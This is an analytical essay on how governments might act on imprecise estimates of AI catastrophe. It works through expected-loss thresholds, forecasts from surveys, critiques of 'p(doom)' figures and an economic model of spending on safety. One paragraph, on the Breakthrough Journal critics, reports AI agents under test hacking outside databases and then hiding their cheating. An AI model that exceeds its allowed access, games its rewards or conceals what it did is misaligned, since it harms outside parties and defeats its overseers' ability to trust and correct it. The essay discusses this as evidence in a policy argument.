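# How to act on AI risk estimates that are imprecise, cannot be checked in time, and concern losses with no clear limit

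## The decision problem and the estimates people have to work with

AI researchers, professional forecasters and people who build AI systems have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a very large disaster. The estimates range from under one in a thousand to one in five and higher. Governments and companies have to decide whether to restrict the technology, and they have to do so before anyone can know which estimate was closest. Some scholars think public policy should not use such estimates. Others would base decisions on the best single estimate, the full range of estimates, or the worst outcome regardless of its probability. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, gives all of them a common vocabulary.

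### Expected loss and the action threshold

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a barrier that costs $1 million and would keep out a river flood. Without the barrier, a flood next year would destroy property worth $50 million. Each combination of an act (build or not build) and a state of the world (flood or no flood) has a loss. The expected loss of an act is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If the probability of a flood is p, not building has an expected loss of $50 million × p, and building costs $1 million whether or not the river floods.

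Building is cheaper whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. This is the action threshold, the probability above which a protective measure costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If the town's records show five floods in the last hundred years, p is about 5%, the expected loss without a barrier is $2.5 million, and the council should build.

Most protective measures are less effective than this barrier. If a measure costs c, the disaster would cost L, and the measure reduces the disaster's probability by a fraction r, the threshold is c/(r × L). A barrier that held in half of all floods would have a threshold of 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%.

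The council doesn't need an exact probability, because it should build the full barrier whether the probability is 3% or 12%. Imprecision is a problem only when the plausible values lie on both sides of the threshold.

With a century of flood records, the council faces what economists call risk, meaning that it knows the possible outcomes and has good grounds for their probabilities. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that many decisions lack such grounds. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, the evidence does not support any one probability, or even a full list of outcomes. In many cases between these two, the evidence rules out some probabilities and leaves open a set of others, called a probability range (a "credal set" in the technical literature). A council with a range of 4% to 6% is very nearly in a situation of risk, while one with a range of 1% to 90%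 is close to knowing nothing.

### Imprecise numbers, late answers and losses without a limit

Besides having records, the council will know by the end of next year whether the flood came, and over the years it can learn whether its hydrologist is reliable. It also knows what the houses are worth, and therefore the most it can lose. People making decisions about an AI catastrophe have none of these advantages. Each one they lack is a separate problem, but people often call them all "uncertainty."

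Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are imprecise because nobody can calculate a frequency from past catastrophes. Forecasters rely on arguments and analogies instead, which lead careful people to very different numbers.

Another problem is that nobody can check the forecast before the decision. This is largely separate from the problem of imprecision. A forecaster might confidently put the risk at exactly 5% by 2100, but a government choosing a policy in 2026 would still have no way to find out whether to trust her. A forecast of next year's rainfall may be very rough, but anybody can score it once that year is over.

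The loss also has no agreed limit. Some would count only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Others include the generations who would never be born, and estimates of their number vary enormously. A loss is unbounded when nobody can give a finite upper limit for it, though each possible loss may be finite. This problem can arise even for a gambler who knows the exact odds, if the game has no cap on the stakes.

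These problems need different remedies. Better evidence would narrow the range of probabilities without reducing disagreement about the size of the loss, and agreeing on that size would not improve a forecaster's track record.

### The current estimates

The most careful recent figures for a catastrophe on the largest scale come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey the institute repeats with new questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. It counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths.

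The institute asked experts for the chance of such a catastrophe from AI under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 median is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

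To combine these figures into one overall probability, a reader would need to know how likely each scenario is. In an earlier LEAP result, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to the facts. This is a guess about colleagues' future opinions, not the probability of the scenario. The institute stopped presenting it as a plain probability after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

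In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow to the size in the question, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

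The panel also answered questions that can be checked much sooner than the figures for 2100. The median expert expects Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's own count will show how accurate the forecast was.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a far broader definition of catastrophe. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. Harm counted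 as catastrophic if, for example, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, under the assumption that nobody takes new measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the highest average. This interval describes how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of experts like these, not the range of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Individual experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

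The 18 figures also can't be added to get the probability of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Its participants know a lot about AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The paper describes the percentages as summaries of expert belief, and they can't support much more than that.

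MIT's summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Such a tolerability limit marks a level of danger that regulators refuse to accept. It differs from an action threshold, which depends on how much a particular measure costs and how well it works.

The estimate that drew the most public attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. On 9 September he wrote that AI "could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The day before, his colleague Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation, accusing the leading companies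 of gambling with people's lives. Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'* that Hubinger spoke for himself, not Anthropic, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

Hubinger's remark is vague as a forecast. "More than 10%" gives a lower bound but no upper bound, and "could kill" might mean that AI will do so or only that it will be able to. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also reported the date inconsistently, as "within the next decade" in the text and "this decade" in the summary above it. Still, Hubinger works on the problem every day, so his remark is evidence of what a well-placed specialist believes.

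| Source | Whose estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert, if progress is slow | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert, if progress is rapid | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
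| Saeri and colleagues | Average of experts, no new measures | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| CBS News | Evan Hubinger | AI "could kill all humans" | About 2036 | Over 10% |

Much of the gap between the estimates in the last column comes from differences in the events they cover, rather than from disagreement among the experts. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe by Saeri and colleagues' definition, but it would not count towards the institute's question about the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi study makes a similar point about older forecasting tournaments, which set a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

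Estimates still differ widely when people answer the same question about the same date, so differences between questions explain only part of the spread. The worked example below takes its range from one such case.

### A worked example: Proceed or Restrict

The costs in this example are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates of what any real policy would cost.

A government can choose Proceed or Restrict. Proceed causes no loss unless a catastrophe occurs, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Restrict causes a loss of 2 units but halves the probability of a catastrophe. The probability under Proceed, p, is between 0.12% and 20%. These are the figures that sceptical and concerned participants, respectively, gave for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

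The 2 units stand for everything that society gives up by restricting AI, which in reality could be a great deal. Experts in the tenth wave of LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*) expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Those forecasts compare two possible worlds and don't measure the effect of any law. But a restriction that slowed useful progress could lead to more deaths, and a fair comparison has to count them.

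The halving is also an assumption, though some expert opinion is roughly consistent with it. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures against AI risks, the average probability of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 21% to about 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The study did not specify the measures, so different experts may have pictured quite different policies.

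The expected loss of Proceed is 1,000 × p. For Restrict it is 2 + 500 × p, because the government loses 2 units for certain and still faces half of the expected loss from Proceed. The two are equal when 500 × p = 2, so the action threshold is 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%.

| Probability of catastrophe under Proceed | Expected loss of Proceed | Expected loss of Restrict | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
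| 0.12% | 1.2 | 2.6 | Proceed |
| 0.4% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | Restrict |
| 5% | 50 | 27 | Restrict |
| 20% | 200 | 102 | Restrict |

The threshold falls inside the range, so the range alone does not settle the choice. A government that believes the sceptics should proceed, and one that believes the concerned group should restrict. Restricting when the true probability is 0.12% adds 1.4 units of expected loss compared with the alternative, while proceeding when it is 20% adds 98. Proponents of the rival views disagree about whether that difference is a good reason to restrict.

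If Restrict cost less than 0.6 units, it would have the lower expected loss at every probability in the range, and a government could adopt it without deciding which forecasters are right. If it cost more than 100 units, Proceed would have the lower expected loss throughout the range. Between those two costs, which differ by a factor of more than 160, the better choice depends on p.

The choice depends just as much on the figure of 1,000 for the catastrophe. With Restrict back at 2 units, a loss of 3,400 would lower the threshold to just below 0.12%, and Restrict would then have the lower expected loss even on the sceptics' estimate. Someone who counts future generations could easily put the loss far higher.

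## The view that these probabilities should not guide public policy

A government that can't tell which value of p to use might decide to use none. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reissued it in October 2026, when such probabilities were getting more public attention than ever. In a new preface, they say the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024.

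Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about existential risk, by which they mostly mean human extinction. They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody has justified any particular figure for existential risk from AI. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a model of how the event would come about, or her own judgement, and they argue that all three fail for AI.

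### Past cases

An inductive estimate is based on the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. A car insurer might use accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change a car accident estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which would have had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

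Extinction from AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried to learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these involved building a machine far more capable than humans or losing control of one, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

A reader commenting in AI as Normal Technology proposed another reference class, the meeting of two societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison assumes an AI that is smarter than people and separate from them, so somebody still has to estimate how likely such an AI is.

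Another reader's objection is harder to answer. If much of the national-security community put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons next year at about 5%, no sensible government would ignore them for lack of a reference class. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, also uses the example of nuclear escalation in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, and notes that countries have only one wartime use of nuclear weapons to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nuclear weapons exist and that specialists know a great deal about them, but that makes nuclear risk different from AI risk only in degree. The lack of a reference class makes an estimate rough, but it doesn't show that the estimate deserves no weight.

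### Models

A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the event would happen. Scientists have such a model for asteroid risk because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. A good model can even settle a question without any past cases. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the energy the reactions could release with the energy the atmosphere would lose. They found that the reactions could not sustain themselves, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later.

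Nobody has equations like these for AI, where the outcome depends on research, commerce and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than anything in asteroid science. It also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such AI.

Some forecasters break the catastrophe into steps instead. One reader in AI as Normal Technology gave a 95% chance that people build AI with general human-level abilities, 65% that they build powerful agents before making them safe becomes easy, 20% that the safety work fails, 50% that the resulting AI is able to take over, and 15% that no friendly AI stops it. Multiplying these gives about 0.9%. Raising each of the last three figures by half would give 3.1%. The calculation lets two people see where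 they disagree, but its inputs are guesses. A second reader objected that many companies are building many systems, so a disaster has more than one chance to happen.

Another comment is that the question itself is poorly defined. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but it's unclear what a world without AI safety work would look like, because AI companies make their systems controllable partly to satisfy customers. Forecasters can give a probability for each policy, as Saeri and colleagues' panel did for a world with new measures and one without, but a government must then rely on two doubtful numbers and the difference between them.

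### Judgement and track records

Without a reference class or a model, a forecaster has only her judgement. Even people who offer figures admit that this is a weak basis. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of doom was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and the lowest quarter of their estimates were close to zero. The highest quarter of expert estimates were therefore at least 100 times the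 lowest quarter of superforecaster estimates. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful AI might do.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show whose estimates to believe. They argue that skill at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting an AI catastrophe, and that a forecast for 2100 takes too long to score. They also argue that scores can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

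Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the truth, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the truthful forecaster had the better score. It would take around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

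So many forecasts are needed because the forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. If the lowest forecast allowed is ε, the average difference between their scores is of the order of ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 to each score. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the average difference, so it is of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹².

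However, the two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions. In a tournament everybody answers the same ones, so most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough to detect exaggeration with either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore hard to detect, but not undetectable, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim it is. The bigger difficulty is finding a thousand rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe that skill at forecasting them is evidence of skill at forecasting the catastrophe.

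Supporters of this view also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may also raise the estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% for something that then happens. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities she thinks possible, and a few high values can pull that average well above the median. But the average is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so this last effect isn't clearly a bias.

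### Numbers, words and pathways

Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers also communicate risk poorly. In their view, experts express vague fears as percentages, which officials then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

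The story can also support the opposite conclusion. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have discovered how differently she used the word. Hickman's main reply is that people who avoid numbers still make claims about the future, using words such as "negligible" that each reader interprets differently.

She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%. They have therefore identified an event that would bring their estimates closer together.

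The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of learning that the risk is one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The mistake is Hickman's, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely". Catching the mistake doesn't show that either person's number is accurate.

Even an accurate number may leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but failed to ask whether it would be supplied by mainframes or by laptops and games consoles.

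Two long-standing defenders of technological progress make a related criticism in the Breakthrough Journal (2026). They also doubt extinction estimates, but they focus less on whether a forecaster can justify a number than on how a disaster would happen. They have concluded from environmental debates that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the useful remedies are less sweeping than people expect. They worry about governments and criminals misusing AI, and they would judge safety by the risk of catastrophe rather than extinction. As one example, they cite a 2025 study by RAND, a US research organisation, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

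Their change of target is sensible, because few policies should depend on whether a disaster leaves survivors. Their emphasis on misuse is less convincing, because one of their own examples counts against it. They describe how AI agents being tested at OpenAI hacked into outside databases in the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, then covered up their cheating. They blame impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. If they are right, software can do harm that nobody intended, without being conscious and without a malicious user. A government that has listed all the pathways must also still divide its budget among them, which requires some view of how likely each one is.

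### Justifying the cost to those who pay it

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to a law that relied on a forecaster's figure if she could not explain her reasoning, even if her judgement were excellent, because a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would lose out, and an official who could cite only a forecaster's hunch could not give them a good reason for the restriction.

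The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer paper by the same two authors, contrasts requiring AI developers to hold a licence with publicly funding defences. The licence restricts freedom in a way that the funding does not, and there is no obvious way to value that restriction in a cost-benefit calculation. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also from the Institute, says that a policy needs stronger justification if the government acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than those who would cause it, or uses emergency powers to get around the normal process.

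Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because those people rely on high estimates. The two therefore examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high.

People who would suffer in a catastrophe can demand a justification too. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has little faith in the forecasts and takes their wide spread as a sign that forecasters are "clueless". But she also told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). It is as reasonable for a member of the public to reject the belief that the danger is negligible as it is for a developer to reject the belief that it is 10%.

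The principle protects the developer only if a state bears less responsibility for permitting a danger than for forbidding an activity. Many people accept this difference, but governments still require makers of medicines and aircraft to show that their products are safe before anyone has been hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that those rules rely on trials and accident records, which would return the argument to the quality of the evidence.

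### What they would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to academic research on these forecasts or to companies using them in private decisions. The exemption for companies is awkward, since a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system is also deciding what risk the public will bear. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them, and Narayanan advises the LEAP forecasting panel.

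People who hold this view also accept expected-value reasoning where they trust the evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) cites a 2019 warning that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, while adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. It also describes policymakers as drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks with well-understood causes, such as large cyberattacks.

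For existential risk, the Knight First Amendment Institute paper recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. It lists early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for people who defend computer networks. The paper rejects restrictions on AI development, arguing that they would probably increase existential risk. If restrictions left only a few companies with powerful models, a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it, and a single leak could defeat the policy.

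Readers of AI as Normal Technology have pointed out that the paper's view is also a forecast. It has no better reference class than the forecasts it is meant to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger to the computer worms that spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The analogy is reasonable, but people worried about extinction offer analogies too. In the 2025 paper, they also cautiously recommend some measures, such as encouraging open model releases, that they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Recommending these measures makes sense only if one thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely.

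In the Proceed/Restrict example, the rule selects neither act, because Restrict does worse than Proceed at the bottom of the range and better at the top. If "negligible" means practically zero, no policy with a net cost can pass, however small the cost.

A policy can be worth adopting whatever the probability of catastrophe if its other benefits exceed its cost. Suppose the government could also choose Prepare, a computer security programme that costs 1 unit, saves 1.5 units by stopping ordinary cyberattacks, and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. Its expected loss is 900 × p − 0.5, which is lower than Proceed's at every probability, so the government should adopt it whichever forecasters it believes. The government must then decide whether to add Restrict, which would cost another 2 units and halve the remaining risk. The action threshold for adding Restrict is 2/450, or about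 0.44%, compared with 0.4% without Prepare, so the government still faces almost the same choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor can settle the choice by placing the burden of proof on those who favor restriction. The government should then not choose Restrict if nobody can justify a probability above 0.44% to the companies that would bear the cost. But this answer rests on their view of legitimate government, not on the unreliability of the estimates. That unreliability is an equally strong objection to a confident claim that p is below 0.44%, and a government that declines to restrict acts just as it would if it believed that claim.

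## The view that one should act on the best single estimate

A government that sets the forecasts aside still has to choose between Proceed and Restrict. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in, therefore think the government should form a point estimate, the single probability that best reflects its evidence. They think it should then choose the act with the lowest expected loss at that probability.

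### The argument for having a number

The main argument for this view is that it keeps choices consistent. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they had assigned a probability to every state of the world and picked the act with the best expected result. A government whose choices don't fit any one probability can waste money without noticing. Suppose its technology ministry rejects Restrict, which costs 2 units and halves the risk, while its security ministry pays 2 units for a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth. Rejecting Restrict makes sense only if p is below 0.4%, and buying the security measure makes sense only if p is above 2%. Restrict would have reduced the risk five times as much for the same money.

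This argument is limited because the choice to proceed fits any p below 0.4%, so it doesn't reveal a particular estimate. A government might also proceed because it accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof, which isn't a belief about p. And one of Savage's conditions is that a person can rank any two acts, but people who prefer to reason with the whole range deny this.

### Turning a spread of opinions into one number

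In the worked example, the sceptical group puts p at 0.12% and the concerned group puts it at 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds instead. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, about 0.017, which is a probability of 1.7%.

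Restrict has the lower expected loss at either average: about 52 units against 101 for Proceed at the arithmetic mean of 10%, and 10.5 against 17 at the geometric mean of 1.7%. But the averages differ by a factor of six, and the choice between them would matter if restricting itself caused a larger loss, between about 8.5 and 50 units. Restrict would then have the lower expected loss under the arithmetic mean and Proceed under the geometric mean, even though no forecaster's estimate had changed.

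The arithmetic mean is the right method if one group has the correct probability and the government thinks each group is equally likely to be right. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, which gives an overall risk of about 10%. The case for using the arithmetic mean is weaker if each group holds a different part of the evidence.

If an incident doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, so the government can conveniently average before or after the news and get the same result. The order matters with the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Averaging the revised forecasts gives 16.8%, while revising the old average gives 18.3%. The two results match if the government also gives more weight to the concerned group, which had thought such an incident more likely.

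A single very high estimate can keep the arithmetic mean high, while very low estimates can pull the geometric mean close to zero. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the geometric mean would be 0.05%, well below the threshold, but the arithmetic mean would still be 10%. If even one forecaster says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say.

Giving the two groups equal weight is also a judgement. With the arithmetic mean, a weight of only 1.4% on the concerned group brings the average up to 0.4%, so a government that proceeds must be almost certain that the sceptics are right. With the geometric mean of odds, the weight needed is about 23%, and many people could sincerely give the concerned group less than that.

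Surveys usually report a median instead, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. This keeps a few answers given carelessly or for attention from moving the result, but it can hide the cases that matter most for an expected loss. If the evidence leaves open a hundred equally likely worlds, with a risk of 0.1% in ninety and 30% in the other ten, the median risk is 0.1% and the average is about 3.1%. A government that used the median would choose Proceed, even though its expected loss is 31 units and Restrict's is about 17.

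The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* makes a similar point about forecasters who are unsure of each step on the way to catastrophe. They may think the world is most likely low-risk, while a minority of high-risk possibilities accounts for most of their average estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians, so they can't be used directly to calculate an expected loss, which requires an average. The median among AI experts in its 2022 tournament was 3%, but a quarter of them gave at least 12%, so the average across all of them must have been at least 3.75% and was probably higher.

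### What a life is worth, and Jones's answer

Calculating an expected loss also requires a figure for the size of the loss. For ordinary risks of death, governments already have one, called the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or from behaviour such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs.

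*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the American value of a life, about $10 million, to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000). That sum is for all of a person's remaining years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

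Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity to avoid the disease. He offers this as a benchmark but acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety spending for ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Jones assumes that people will build AI in any case, so the only choice is how much to spend on safety. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth just as much as the consumption it replaces. This gives the formula

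s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, v is the value of a person's future life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. As a cautious first guess, Jones takes η as 0.01, δ as 1% and v as 180 (roughly $10 million divided by $56,000). Their product is 1.8%.

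In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it increases. In the baseline case, the risk without any spending is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, and he changes one assumption at a time to see how the result changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
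|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as a group the size of today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In his model, spending is not worthwhile if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if either measure of effectiveness is a fifth of its baseline value.

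However, the results are inconsistent with the value of life used to derive them. In the baseline case, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but the payments total about $88,000 per person, even if income is only the $56,000 that Jones uses for consumption.

Jones's model appears to count the safety bought by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. His test for whether to spend anything multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the value of eliminating all of that risk (60% of a year's GDP), and the length of the period (10 years). The product is 3, and he takes any figure above 1 to justify some spending. But spending for ten years also costs ten times as much, so the test should leave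 out the 10, which reduces the product to 0.3. A more exact calculation from his formula suggests that even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

Once the cost of all ten years is included, the baseline case supports spending nothing, and 15.8% of GDP would be right only if the initial risk were 10%. The share of simulations that support spending nothing would also rise. Jones's opening calculation still holds, since a measure that removed a 1% risk of death for less than $100,000 per person would be worth buying, but the calculation does not show whether such a measure exists.

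Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He praises Jones for tackling an important problem with so little data, but points out that Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear. He says the AI danger is more speculative, and it is less obvious what the safety money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Climate trends are more predictable, and the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change.

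He also questions the surveys used to estimate the probability. People tend to overstate small probabilities, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Some critics he quotes go further and accuse the organisers of one large survey of framing it to cause alarm.

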